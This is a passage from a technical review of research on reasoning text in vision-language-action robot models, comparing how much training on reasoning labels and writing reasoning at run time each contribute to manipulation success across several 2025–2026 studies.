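- **Reasoning dropout.** The model learns to write reasoning and then act, with random gaps in the reasoning.
- **Supplied context.** The reasoning appears before the action, again with random gaps, but the training objective ignores the reasoning tokens. The model learns to use the text without learning to write it. Chen and colleagues call this "scaffolding".
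- **Thinking tokens.** A row of identical full stops replaces the reasoning. The row has a random length between 50 and 350 in training, roughly as long as real reasoning text, and 100, 200 or 300 in the tests.

None of these versions generates reasoning text when the robot acts. Chen and colleagues compared them with full ECoT, which does, and with a baseline trained only on actions.

### Results in simulation

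The simulated tests used MiniVLA, a model with 1 billion parameters, on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 tabletop tasks. All the test instructions had appeared in training. Chen and colleagues used the standard layout and built two variants, one in which objects could start outside their usual areas and another that also added one or two irrelevant objects. Each of the nine models (counting the three lengths of thinking tokens separately) attempted every task 50 times in each of the three settings, for a total of 121,500 trials.

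| Version | Standard layout | Average of three variants | Change from baseline average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECoT, writing text at run time | 90.8% | 76.6% | +9.2 |
| Reasoning dropout, no text | 89.4% | 76.4% | +9.0 |
| Pre-training | 87.1% | 72.8% | +5.4 |
| Supplied context | 84.1% | 70.3% | +2.9 |
| Co-training | 84.2% | 69.3% | +1.9 |
| Baseline | 82.0% | 67.4% | |
| Thinking tokens | 78.9–79.8% | 63.4–63.9% | −3.8 |

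Using reasoning dropout as S(1,0) splits the average gain of 9.2 points into a training effect of 9.0 and a run-time effect of 0.2, with a margin of error of about 1 point. On the standard layout alone, the training effect is 7.4 points and the run-time effect is 1.4.

Full ECoT and the dropout model are separately trained networks, so small differences between them could come from training. But Chen and colleagues report that the dropout model did best on LIBERO-90 whether or not it wrote its reasoning, which supports the same conclusion within a single network. On these tasks, a developer could turn off the written reasoning with almost no loss in performance. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) describes a method based on this idea that uses written reasoning only during training.

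Four of the results fit into a grid that helps to show where the training effect comes from. All four models act without writing:

| | Actions never follow reasoning text in training | Actions often follow reasoning text in training |
|---|---|---|
| Does not learn to write reasoning | 67.4% (baseline) | 70.3% (supplied context) |
| Learns to write reasoning | 69.3% (co-training) | 76.4% (dropout) |

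Learning to write the text adds 1.9 points by itself, and seeing the text before acting adds 2.9. Dropout, which combines the two, adds 9.0 points, more than their sum of 4.8. The model seems to benefit most when it learns to produce the information and act on it in the same example.

This is good evidence that the content of the labels matters, but weaker evidence about representations. Chen and colleagues inferred what had changed inside the models from how well the robot performed, without examining any model's internal vectors. They explain the poor result of co-training by saying that the network learns reasoning and actions in largely separate parameters, which is plausible but untested. They suggest that a larger set of reasoning data might force the two tasks to share more parameters.

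The recipes don't cleanly separate the first two explanations either. Chen and colleagues count the 5.4-point gain from pre-training as support for better representations, but it could also support an easier learning sequence, because a model that learns to locate the carrot before it learns to move the arm is learning in stages. The supplied-context version tests the learning-sequence explanation more directly, and its gain of 2.9 points is small.

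### What the thinking tokens rule out

The thinking tokens lowered the score at all three lengths, so extra computation of this kind does not explain ECoT's gain. However, a row of full stops only gives the network more room to compute. It doesn't let the model write down an interim result and use it as new input, as ECoT does when it writes the carrot's coordinates and continues from them. The test therefore doesn't rule out that this kind of computation helps.

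Chen and colleagues make this point in their appendix, drawing on theoretical work about transformers. A fixed-size transformer can solve some step-by-step problems, such as long arithmetic, only if it writes out the intermediate results. Filler tokens do not extend the range of solvable problems in the same way. It is unclear whether robot control involves such problems, since locating an object is not much like doing long arithmetic. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that a 1B model needs more parallel computation on LIBERO, but it provides little evidence about whether a robot would benefit from working through a problem in sequence.

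### Why writing helped on the real arm

Chen and colleagues then tested four versions on a real WidowX arm, using OpenVLA with 7 billion parameters and the BridgeData V2 recordings. They ran 444 trials, or 111 per version. Here the text made a visible difference. The table gives the number of successes, worked out from the published percentages:

| Tasks | Full ECoT | Pre-training, no text | ECoT with text off | Baseline |
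|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pick-and-place (30 trials) | 27 | 27 | 21 | 22 |
| Familiar but harder to tell apart (14) | 11 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Target placed high up (12) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Left and right (28) | 23 | 25 | 23 | 20 |
| Placing unfamiliar objects (18) | 12 | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Reaching for a named object (9) | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All tasks (111) | 86 (77.5%) | 77 (69.4%) | 67 (60.4%) | 56 (50.5%) |

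Full ECoT beat the baseline by 27 points. If ECoT with the text off serves as S(1,0), training accounts for 10 points and writing out the reasoning at run time accounts for 17. The 17-point estimate has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the run-time effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The model may also have had too little training in acting without text. Chen and colleagues call this version "reasoning dropout", as they do in simulation, but they did not train a new model for it. They used the ECoT model released by Zawalski and colleagues, which had some training in acting directly because many of the recordings in its training data happened to lack reasoning labels. If that training was insufficient, the score of 60.4% is too low and the run-time effect of 17 points is too high.

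Results on the familiar pick-and-place tasks suggest that this happened. With its text off, ECoT succeeded in 21 of 30 trials, about the same as the baseline. The pre-trained model also generated no text but matched full ECoT with 27 successes. So these tasks did not require written reasoning, and either ECoT was poorly prepared to act with its text off or its score was low by chance.

Full ECoT's lead over the pre-trained model is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 12, so it could be due to chance. Most of that lead comes from one group of nine trials, in which the robot had to reach for the ketchup, a wrench or a mallet. ECoT succeeded in six of them and the pre-trained model in none. In the remaining 102 trials, ECoT succeeded 80 times and the pre-trained model 77 times.

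Chen and colleagues think writing out the reasoning helps more on Bridge because its tasks are more varied. LIBERO-90 has only 90 tasks, and the plan, subtasks and object names hardly change from one attempt at a task to the next. A model can memorise them, so writing them out adds nothing. Bridge contains thousands of tasks, and its tests include objects the model has never handled.

The failures they describe fit this account. With the text off, the robot often went for the wrong object or hit an obstacle. In two examples, the model grasped an unfamiliar object correctly only when it first wrote out a bounding box for it. In another, the arm ran into a raised platform and a pot with the text off, but lifted high enough when the model wrote out its movements. Turning the text off made no difference to the left-and-right tasks, perhaps because the Bridge instructions use "left" and "right"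 so often that the model had learned them anyway.

These examples are suggestive, but Chen and colleagues selected them afterwards, and the counts are less clear-cut. ECoT did better than the pre-trained model when the target was high up, by 7 to 4, but slightly worse at placing unfamiliar objects, by 12 to 14. If writing a box were the only good way to find an unfamiliar object, the pre-trained model should have done badly there.

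The comparison between LIBERO and Bridge also does not isolate the effect of task variety. The Bridge model was seven times larger and ran on a real arm. Its labels came from error-prone object detectors, whereas the simulator supplied exact positions for LIBERO. The LIBERO model also carried out ten actions after each piece of text, while the Bridge model produced one action at a time. Any of these differences could change how much the text helps. A cleaner experiment would train one model on increasingly varied sets of tasks and test it with and without the text after each.

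Another possible reason for the result in simulation is that the small model made little use of the reasoning it wrote. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) points out that imitation training alone cannot guarantee that the text influences the action. The human corrections show such an influence for the 7B model on Bridge, but Chen and colleagues did not report a similar test for the 1B model on LIBERO. Memorised text and ignored text would both give a run-time effect of zero, but a supervisor can use the text to change what the robot does only if the text influences the action.

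### Other models and tasks

Chen and colleagues tested only four of the versions on the 7B model. They tried co-training, supplied context and thinking tokens only at 1B and only in simulation, so the ranking of those recipes may not hold for larger models. The ranking of the two recipes they tried in both settings did change, with dropout doing better than pre-training on LIBERO but worse on Bridge. It's also hard to predict how model size would change the effect of reasoning at run time. A larger model may learn more from the reasoning labels in training and then gain less from writing out its reasoning, but it may also write better reasoning.

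Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found much the same pattern with a 3B model. They trained it in three modes, each set by a word in the prompt. In half the examples, the model wrote its thoughts and then acted. In a quarter, it acted directly, which gave it practice in acting without writing thoughts first. In the remaining quarter, it acted on thoughts supplied to it, without the original instruction.

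On nine simulated tasks, such as stacking a tower, this model did about as well acting directly, without writing thoughts first, as an ECoT-style model that wrote its thoughts every time. Mazzaglia and colleagues also report that their own model performed similarly with and without written thoughts. This extends the LIBERO result to a model three times the size. But the tasks were again simple, with a vacuum gripper and mostly plain shapes, and the thoughts contained only a subtask and a rough direction of movement.

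The clearest attempt to repeat parts of the work by Chen and colleagues found smaller or more uneven gains. In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1B architecture on LIBERO-90. It reached 75.9% without reasoning and 78.6% when it trained on and generated the full set of reasoning steps. This 2.7-point gain is smaller than the 8.8 points Chen and colleagues found on the standard layout. The two baselines also differ by 6 points, so something else about the training must have differed, and the benefit of reasoning seems to depend on it.

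Ganai and colleagues also tested a 7B model on a real WidowX arm with its text suppressed, which gives another measure of the training effect. They first gave the model some extra training without reasoning, so that it could act directly. Each model made 13 attempts at each of nine tasks:

| Tasks | No reasoning in training | Full reasoning in training, text off |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 24 of 39 | 35 of 39 |
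| Unfamiliar target object | 17 of 39 | 14 of 39 |
| Distracting objects or events | 21 of 39 | 25 of 39 |
| All tasks | 62 of 117 (53%) | 74 of 117 (63%) |

The overall training effect of 10 points is almost the same as Chen and colleagues measured by switching off ECoT's text, but nearly all of it comes from familiar tasks. With unfamiliar targets, the model trained on reasoning did slightly worse than the model trained without it. Chen and colleagues' pre-trained model, by contrast, placed unfamiliar objects in 14 of 18 trials, compared with 4 of 18 for its baseline. Neither study has enough of these trials to settle whether reasoning supervision helps a robot with unfamiliar objects. Ganai and colleagues attribute their model's weaker result to labels that list every visible object, relevant or not, and a version trained on trimmed reasoning did much better on the unfamiliar targets.

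The experiments also included larger models, with 4B parameters for driving and 30B for choosing the paths of legged robots. In driving, full reasoning led to fewer collisions than no reasoning but made the planned path slightly less accurate. The models compared were trained separately, so we can't tell how much of either change came from writing out the reasoning.

### A contrary result on longer tasks

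Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *R^3* that writing out reasoning at run time improves generalization beyond what a model gains from training on reasoning alone. To test this, they compared their model with versions that trained on reasoning but wrote none, and varied how much reasoning the model could write.

In their system, a vision-language model looks at the scene, reasons in ordinary sentences and then issues a short instruction such as "push the blue cube to the green star". A separate controller, which the researchers leave unchanged, carries out the instruction. The simulated tasks, such as arranging blocks into a V or packing groceries with two arms, take many steps.

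For the block tasks, the model first imitates examples of reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash, which stands in for a human expert. It then trains on situations for which the researchers have only the expert's instruction. The model writes its own reasoning and instruction, and another model scores them, giving a reward if the instruction means the same as the expert's and the reasoning explains why it fits the situation. For the groceries, Wu and colleagues skip the imitation stage and use only rewards.

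Several differences from ECoT could explain the result. ECoT learns to copy labels, some of which may be useless for control, whereas this training rewards reasoning that leads to a good instruction. Reasoning also has more opportunity to help on these tasks, which Wu and colleagues chose because the robot has to track partial progress and recover from the controller's mistakes. They argue that reasoning can't help much on short tasks that a model can solve from the current image. Most of the LIBERO-90 tasks are of this kind.

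The text also serves as memory. At each step the model receives its own previous response, so it can continue an earlier plan. In tests with the Gemini expert, access to the previous response raised success from 44.9% to 51.0% at arranging blocks in a line and from 52.3% to 57.6% at making a V. Part of the benefit of writing could therefore come from having a record, which a model given only the current image lacks.

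Wu and colleagues describe earlier work as finding little extra benefit from writing structured reasoning at run time. That is accurate for LIBERO-90 but not for Bridge, where ECoT dropped 17 points when Chen and colleagues switched off its text. Wu and colleagues' own evidence comes only from simulation and concerns the choice of the next instruction, not the details of a movement. The controller receives only the short instruction, not the reasoning behind it, so a supervisor who wants to stop a bad movement needs to check only that instruction.

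## Which reasoning content helps, and whether more of it keeps helping

Some parts of a model's reasoning text may help while others do harm. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (June 2026), from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities in China, is the largest study to test them separately. It found that describing the next movement raised success, while goals, plans and subtasks on their own did not. The paper also introduces ERVLA, a model that trains on reasoning text but acts without writing it. ERVLA kept improving as reasoning data was added, while a model that learned to write the text before each action eventually got worse.

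Other experiments from 2026 suggest that writing out reasoning at run time helps, especially on long tasks, but their baselines make it hard to judge how much.

### Eight kinds of reasoning text

ERVLA added reasoning labels to 978,743 recordings (about 2,592 hours) from five public robot datasets. Qwen3.5-397B, a large vision-language model, used selected frames from each recording to write a goal, a plan, a list of subtasks and an explanation of each subtask. An object detector drew boxes around the objects.

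The movement descriptions, such as "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", came from the robot's recorded motion, as in ECoT. The image-space path is a sequence of pixel positions that the gripper was about to pass through. Both labels are therefore close to the action, whereas the goal mostly restates the instruction.

To compare the fields, the team trained Qwen3-VL-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter vision-language model, to write a chosen set of them and then output its movements as FAST tokens. Some versions trained only on VLABench demonstrations. Others first trained on BridgeData V2 with the same kinds of labels, either keeping the reasoning text in every example or removing it from half of the examples (reasoning dropout). The table gives the average success rate on VLABench without reasoning text, then the change in percentage points for each set of fields.

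| Fields in the text | VLABench training only | After Bridge | After Bridge, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| Plan | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Subtask | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Explanation of the subtask | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Movement description | +4.1 | +2.0 | +1.9 |
| Image-space path | +4.8 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Gripper position | −0.7 | −5.6 | −0.8 |
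| Object boxes | −1.4 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
| Movement and explanation | +5.2 | +3.0 | +3.2 |
| Subtask, movement and path | +7.4 | +3.7 | +4.4 |
| All eight | +8.2 | +2.5 | +4.0 |

Only the movement description and the path helped on their own. The team concludes that high-level text becomes useful when the model also writes a concrete movement. For example, the model might explain that the cup is still on the counter and then write "move left and down." Adding the explanation to the movement description raised the gain from 4.1 to 5.2 points.

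The evidence that subtasks help is weaker. The subtask, movement and path together gave 7.4 points, less than the 8.9 points that the separate gains from movement and path add up to. No version combined movement and path without the subtask. All the verbal fields together gave 4.9 points, slightly less than movement and explanation alone.

The benefit also shrank once the model had been trained on more robot data. Using all eight fields added 8.2 points without Bridge but at most 4.0 after training on it. After that training, the set of three fields also did better than all eight.

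The paper gives no error margins, but its scores come in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 attempts on each of the five VLABench tracks. If so, the margin of error for a difference between two averages is about 2 points. Chance would then not explain the gains from movement and path, but it could explain the losses from goals, plans and subtasks.

On every track, adding the goal lowered success by exactly 1.2 points, and adding all eight fields raised it by exactly 8.2. This regularity is strange, because with 500 attempts per track, chance alone should make such differences vary by a few points. The paper doesn't explain it, so the exact figures need an independent repeat.

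In a second experiment, the same paper trained nine vision-language models with and without the full set of fields. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the fields raised average success on VLABench from 24.4% to 28.2%. This gain of 3.8 points is smaller than the 8.2 points in the first experiment, mainly because the version without text did better than it had there.

The effect also varied widely across the nine models. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 18.0% to 30.0%, while PaliGemma-2-3B, a successor to the backbone of π0, fell from 19.5% to 14.0%. Only the two models that ranked lowest on general image-and-language tests got worse. A model may need to be fairly capable before long reasoning text helps it.

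### How reasoning text can do harm

Reasoning text can lower performance while the robot is working, because the action depends on whatever the model has just written. With c for the reasoning text, and the other symbols as before, the model computes:

π(a, c | o, ℓ) = π(c | o, ℓ) × π(a | o, ℓ, c)

In training, c is the label attached to the recording, but on the robot the model generates c itself and can make mistakes. If it writes the potato's position where the carrot's should be, the arm may reach for the potato, and the training data included few examples of recovering from such an error. Longer text also creates more opportunities for mistakes. If a model got each of eight fields right 95% of the time, independently, it would get all eight right only 66% of the time.

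Bad labels can also harm the model during training, even if the robot never writes out any reasoning when it acts. A detector may place the carrot's box correctly in one frame and 20 pixels away in the next, although nothing has moved. The model then has to learn different answers for almost the same image, which it can do only by memorising the detector's errors. This changes the internal vectors it also uses to choose movements. The ERVLA paper calls this "CoT contamination".

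The results for object boxes fit this explanation. The VLABench labels came from replaying the demonstrations in the simulator, so they were nearly exact, and boxes lowered performance by only 1.4 points. On Bridge, where the labels were less reliable, the loss was 6.1 points, which reasoning dropout reduced to 1.0.

But a model trained on bad boxes also generates bad boxes, so errors at run time could have caused part of the loss. Dropout could help with either problem. It halves the number of noisy labels in training, and if the robot then acts without generating text, no errors in the text can affect its actions. The paper doesn't specify whether the dropout versions generated text during the test.

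Noise alone also doesn't explain why the gripper's position and its path had different effects. The path consists of future positions of the same gripper, so errors in locating it should affect both. Yet after Bridge pre-training, adding the position lowered performance by 5.6 points, while adding the path still raised it by 1.4. This may be because even a rough path shows which way to move, while a rough current position adds little to what the camera already shows.

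For the full dataset, the team labelled boxes only in some frames and left out doubtful ones. Where they knew the camera's exact position, they calculated the gripper's location from the arm's pose instead of detecting it in the image.

### How ERVLA trains on text and acts without it

ERVLA learns from all eight fields, but a switch in the prompt turns the reasoning text off in half of its training examples. In the benchmark tests, it normally acts with the text off. An action network produces the movement by flow matching, much like π0's action expert. This network takes as input the internal vectors that the backbone computes for the images, the instruction and, if the switch is on, the reasoning text.

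The team added a second task to make these vectors useful for control. The backbone itself proposes five action chunks, and training penalises only the error of the best one:

loss = min over n of | A(n) − A* |

Here A(n) is the nth proposal and A* is the recorded chunk. The backbone also learns to predict the size of each proposal's error. The action network has no access to the part of the sequence where the backbone makes these proposals, because the team found that it would otherwise rely on them as a shortcut.

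ERVLA scored 86.9% on LIBERO-Plus and 53.2% on VLABench, compared with 70.8% and 40.9% for a version with no reasoning text in training. Since ERVLA doesn't need to write text in these tests, the gaps of 16 and 12 points are best read as effects of training on reasoning text. The gains also depend on the rest of the design. A version that trained on the reasoning text but made no action proposals scored 61.9% on LIBERO-Plus, below the version trained without the text.

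The model seems mainly to have learned to connect what the camera shows with how the arm must move, which is also what the movement and path labels describe. On LIBERO-Plus, the largest gain came when the arm started from an unfamiliar pose, where success rose from 43.2% to 75.3%. Better common sense doesn't seem to explain the gains, since reasoning supervision on VLABench added 17 points on tasks resembling the training data but only 5 on the commonsense track.

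In the same comparison, π0.5 reached similar scores without reasoning supervision on this scale, with 85.5% on LIBERO-Plus and 48.1% on VLABench. In 100 real-robot trials per model, ERVLA succeeded 55% of the time and π0.5 53%. When instructions named objects indirectly, as in "put away the object that is not a fruit", ERVLA led 42% to 31%, but each model had only about 25 such trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

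ERVLA can write reasoning at run time, but none of the paper's tables compares the finished model with and without that text, so the text's run-time effect is unknown. The paper does compare ERVLA with ECoT, which scored 24.3% on LIBERO-Plus and succeeded in 24% of the real trials, but ECoT is an older, separately built model. OpenVLA-OFT, which shares ECoT's OpenVLA base but writes no reasoning and outputs movements in chunks, scored 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus. Much of ECoT's low score could therefore come from how it produces movements.

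A closer comparison uses Qwen3-VL-4B, ERVLA's backbone. When trained to write all the fields before its FAST tokens, it averaged 28.2% on VLABench, 25 points below ERVLA. But the version of ERVLA trained without reasoning text scored 40.9%, so about half of that gap is unrelated to reasoning.

### More data, with and without writing

The ERVLA team also tested whether more reasoning labels help more. They took the Qwen model that outputs FAST tokens, trained it with all the fields and reasoning dropout, and added pre-training datasets one at a time. Without pre-training, the model averaged 28.1% on VLABench. Compared with that baseline, its score was 0.6 points higher with Bridge, 0.4 points lower once Fractal was added, 1.1 points lower after MolmoAct, and 3.1 points lower after DROID. Scores on LIBERO also ended about 2 points lower.

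ERVLA, by contrast, improved steadily on both LIBERO-Plus and VLABench as the team added data. The paper concludes that reasoning text scales well as a training signal but poorly when the model must write it before its action tokens. It argues that the text varies in length and quality, and that errors in the text disturb the tokens that follow.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The added datasets introduced different robots, cameras and rooms as well as more text, and the token model may have handled this wider mixture badly. The team reports no matching series in which that model trained on the same recordings without reasoning. ERVLA also produces its actions with a separate network and learns from the five proposals, so the two series differ in more than whether the model writes out its reasoning. To separate these causes, the team would have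 to repeat both series with the reasoning labels removed.

### Why subtasks helped π0.5 but not the Qwen model

The 0.6-point loss from subtasks is within chance, but π0.5 did household chores clearly better with subtasks than without them. It is unclear why only one of the two experiments showed a benefit.

Task length is a likely reason. The π0.5 chores took several steps each. The VLABench demonstrations used for training average about 115 time steps, compared with 276 for LIBERO's long-task suite, although the ERVLA paper describes VLABench as a long-horizon benchmark. A subtask can add little to an instruction to move one object.

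The two models also use the subtask differently. In π0.5 it replaces the instruction, whereas the Qwen model receives both when it outputs its movements. A redundant subtask therefore gives the Qwen model almost no help, but a wrong one can still mislead it.

How often the model writes may matter too. π0.5 keeps the same subtask for several movements. The Qwen model writes its text again before each action chunk, which gives it more chances to switch to the wrong step.

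Label quality is a less convincing explanation. People labelled the subtasks for π0.5, while a vision-language model labelled them for the Qwen experiment. But if poor labels were the problem, adding the automatic Bridge labels should have made subtasks more harmful, as it did with boxes. The loss from subtasks hardly changed, going from 0.6 to 0.7 points. However, π0.5's training also included the expert's commands, which no automatic label supplies.

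### Removing one field from a model that writes

Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Think, Act*, present GTA-VLA, which still generates its reasoning at run time. It writes a task field with the subtasks and relevant objects, a vision field with the target region and the place to grasp, and a path for the gripper. A separate action network reads the internal vectors behind this text, along with new camera images.

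The full model succeeded in 81.2% of trials on four WidowX arm tasks in SimplerEnv, a simulation of real robot set-ups. Removing the path lowered this to 78.1%, removing the task field to 68.8% and removing the vision field to 66.7%. A version that reasoned in free-form prose succeeded in 65.6% of trials.

This ranking is almost the reverse of ERVLA's, where the path helped most and boxes did harm. This may be partly because the ERVLA team added one field to a model that had none, while Ling and colleagues removed one from a model that had all three. If the vision field already marks the object and the grasping point, the action network can work out much of the path on its own.

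These versions all come from the same model, so comparing them is fairer than comparing rival systems. But every version still reasons, so the experiment can't show what reasoning adds to a model that acts directly. X-VLA, a separately built model without reasoning text, scored 76.0% on the same tasks, higher than the versions of GTA-VLA that lacked the task or vision field. A model designed around three fields may just perform badly when one is missing.

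The samples are also small, with 24 trials per task, or 96 per version. Removing the task field led to 12 fewer successes, 10 of them on a single task involving an eggplant. The 3-point loss from removing the path could easily be chance.

On LIBERO, GTA-VLA scored 98.6% and X-VLA 98.1%, so even a perfect model could have beaten X-VLA by only 1.9 points.

Ling and colleagues also gave GTA-VLA outside help with locating objects. When the target was unfamiliar, the model succeeded 27.8% of the time with a detailed instruction. A point on the object, taken from the simulator, raised this to 40.9%, and a box around it to 56.9%. Accurate boxes can thus be very useful, which suggests that the harm they did in the Bridge experiment came from poor labels.

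### A reasoning gain mixed with reinforcement learning

Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Thinker*, let the model zoom in on part of the camera image while it reasons. It might write that it needs a better view of a handle, receive an enlarged picture of that area, and then continue reasoning or act. The model first imitated reasoning text from Qwen3-VL-30B and then learned by reinforcement learning. In this second stage it tried each task several times, and training made the more successful attempts more likely. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training favours it, is

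A(i) = (R(i) − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where R(i) depends on whether the robot completed the task, plus a small reward for text in the right format. Nothing in the reward checks whether the reasoning is correct.

VLA-Thinker scored 97.5% on LIBERO, 6.5 points more than OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same backbone and was the starting point for its training. But VLA-Thinker also received extra reinforcement learning, along with reasoning text and a zoom tool. Reinforcement learning can improve a robot's movements without any reasoning, so the 6.5-point gain can't be attributed to reasoning. A fair baseline would be OpenVLA-OFT trained with the same reinforcement learning but no reasoning text.

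The choice of baseline matters even more when scores are near 100%. VLA-Thinker scores 97.5% on LIBERO, up from a starting score of 91.0%. Wang and colleagues fed VLA-Thinker images from a single camera, while the official OpenVLA-OFT also uses one on the robot's wrist. Ling and colleagues list OpenVLA-OFT at 95.3%, which would leave VLA-Thinker only 2.2 points ahead. X-VLA, which doesn't reason in text, scores higher than VLA-Thinker, at 98.1%.

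### Does reasoning help more on longer tasks?

The clearest sign that task length matters comes from Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking VLA*. They started from the π0.5 architecture and made the model write a short text about the next state of the scene, generate a picture of that state, and then write a second text about the action needed to reach it. They tested it on a real two-armed ALOHA robot, with 20 trials per task:

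| Version | Hang a cup (1 step) | Arrange blocks (2) | Place cubes (2) | Make breakfast (3) | Complete an equation (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90% | 90% | 85% | 70% | 90% |
| No first text | 90% | 90% | 80% | 55% | 80% |
| No second text | 90% | 80% | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Picture only | 90% | 80% | 75% | 40% | 50% |
| Subtask only | 90% | 85% | 75% | 45% | 50% |

Every version hung up the cup equally often. On the two longest tasks, the full model led the picture-only and subtask-only versions by 25 to 40 points. With 20 trials, a 25-point difference on one task could still be chance, but the full model led on both tasks.

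In the equation task, the robot receives an arithmetic problem such as 24 − 18 and must pick up the block with the answer. The reasoning text can hold the intermediate result that the robot needs to choose the right block. Few household chores require such an intermediate result.

The versions in the table belong to the same model family and all produce some reasoning or a predicted picture, so the table has no direct-action baseline. Lu and colleagues also tested π0.5, a separately built model, which scored 60% and 80% on the two long tasks, within 10 points of the full model on both. It did much better than the subtask-only version, although it also works from subtasks. The reduced versions may be unusually weak, which would exaggerate the benefit of the full reasoning chain. Lu and colleagues don't explain whether they retrained each version or only switched parts off. If they only switched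 parts off, the model had little practice working without them, since training removed each of the two texts in only 10% of examples and both together in about 1%.

Because failures compound, any improvement would also help more on longer tasks. A change that raises success on each step from 80% to 90% adds 10 points on a one-step task but 22 points on a task with three independent steps. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they skipped a stage of pre-training in which the model learned to act from a wide range of robot recordings. Performance fell by 5 points on the cup task, 40 on breakfast and 50 on the equation. So the pattern alone doesn't prove that reasoning has a special role in long tasks, such as keeping track of what comes next.

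Their simulated results are less regular. In clean scenes on the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark, the model scored 0.8 points lower than BagelVLA on one-step tasks, but 15.2 points higher on two-step tasks and 4.2 points higher on three-step tasks. BagelVLA also writes text and predicts images, so this compares two ways of reasoning.

*HALO* (Shou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline without reasoning on the same benchmark. Its model writes text and predicts a picture of the next subgoal before it acts. Across 50 tasks with 100 trials each, the model succeeded 80.5% of the time in clean scenes, against 75.3% for a version without the text and picture. In scenes with randomised conditions, it succeeded 26.4% of the time, against 21.2%. The gain is about 5 points in both settings, with a margin of error of less than 2, but it combines the effects of the text and the picture.

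Ten of the tasks in their main results table also appear in the ThinkingVLA paper, which sorts them by number of steps. Averaging them by length gives:

| Tasks | Clean scenes, without → with reasoning | Randomised scenes, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Six one-step tasks | 94.0% → 94.0% | 16.5% → 21.5% |
| Four three-step tasks | 73.8% → 85.0% | 13.8% → 17.8% |

In clean scenes, reasoning made no difference on one-step tasks and added 11 points on three-step tasks. But success on the one-step tasks was already 94%, which left little to gain. In randomised scenes, where every version had plenty of room to improve, reasoning added 5 points on one-step tasks and 4 on three-step tasks. Some of the apparent effect of task length may therefore come from difficulty. Results on two tasks that look like single actions, using a stamp and turning a switch, also suggest this. Without reasoning,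 the model often failed at both even in clean scenes. Reasoning raised its success rate from 49% to 60% on the stamp and from 58% to 65% on the switch.

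## Whether a robot's actions follow its written reasoning

A higher success rate when a robot writes out its reasoning first doesn't show that its actions follow that reasoning. The model may have worked out both the text and the movement from the same image, and the improvement may come from the extra computation of writing.

The text may influence the arm's actions even when the run-time effect is near zero. For example, removing the sentence "pick up the cup" changes nothing if the model would have picked up the cup anyway, but replacing "cup" with "bowl" might still send the arm to the bowl.

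Researchers can test this directly by holding the images and the instruction fixed and changing only the text. With c for the original text and c′ for the altered one, they compare

π(a | o, ℓ, c) with π(a | o, ℓ, c′)

At a single moment, any difference between the two runs must come from the text. Over a whole task, the runs differ more because different movements lead to different images, but the text still caused the first difference.

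Replacing a robot's written reasoning with gibberish tests only whether the text affects its actions at all. To test whether the robot follows the meaning, researchers have to substitute different reasoning that makes sense and check whether the arm moves accordingly. The human corrections in the original ECoT experiments were a test of this kind, although they also gave the robot information it lacked.

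### DeepThinkVLA and its developers' own test

Three teams have run such tests on DeepThinkVLA, including the team that developed it. DeepThinkVLA is an open 2.9-billion-parameter model built from the released weights of π0-FAST, the version of π0 that outputs FAST tokens. Before each chunk of ten movements, it writes a few sentences about where the relevant objects are and what to do next. It then computes all 70 numbers in the chunk, seven for each movement, in a single pass. That pass takes in the images, the instruction and the text, so the design doesn't force the arm to depend on the text.

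The developers trained it in two stages. It first learned to imitate LIBERO demonstrations from 273,465 frames with reasoning text attached. A large vision-language model had written the text for moments when the gripper opened or closed, and a smaller model wrote it for the frames in between. The second stage was reinforcement learning in simulation, with much the same reward as in VLA-Thinker. Every token in a successful attempt received the same credit.

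According to *DeepThinkVLA*, this second stage links the text to the action because it makes text that leads to failure less likely. But when an attempt succeeds, a sentence that had no influence on it gets as much credit as one that did.

The developers then replaced the text at run time, either with empty placeholders or with random content:

| Text supplied before the action | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Long | All four suites |
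|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 96.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| Placeholders | 96.0% | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| Random content | 60.2% | 87.8% | 85.1% |

Removing the text barely lowered the score, while random text lowered it by 12 points, mostly on LIBERO-Goal. According to the developers, the model uses its text when there is any and otherwise relies on what it has learned to do from the images.

The table may mix two versions of the model. Elsewhere, the paper reports the first row's scores for the model before reinforcement learning and the second row's scores for the model after it. Within each version, placeholders lowered the average by only 0.4 or 0.5 points, so the conclusion about removing the text holds. It is unclear which version received the random text.

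The developers also trained a version with no reasoning text at any stage. After reinforcement learning, it scored 93.8%, compared with 97.0% for the full model, and they credit the 3.2-point difference to the reasoning. The full model scored 96.5% when placeholders replaced its reasoning text, so by the split used earlier, 2.7 points come from training on the text and 0.5 from writing it at run time. On LIBERO-Long, the corresponding differences were 3.4 and 2.6 points, with margins of error of about 3.4 and 2.7 points.

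To support their claim about reinforcement learning, the developers ran a harder test in which they changed the limits on the arm's joints. The arm then had to carry out the same plan with different movements. The model without reinforcement learning lost 32.0 points, almost the same as π0-FAST, which writes no text and lost 31.6. The full model, with reinforcement learning, lost 24.4. The developers conclude that before reinforcement learning the text only imitated the style of the labels and had no influence on the action.

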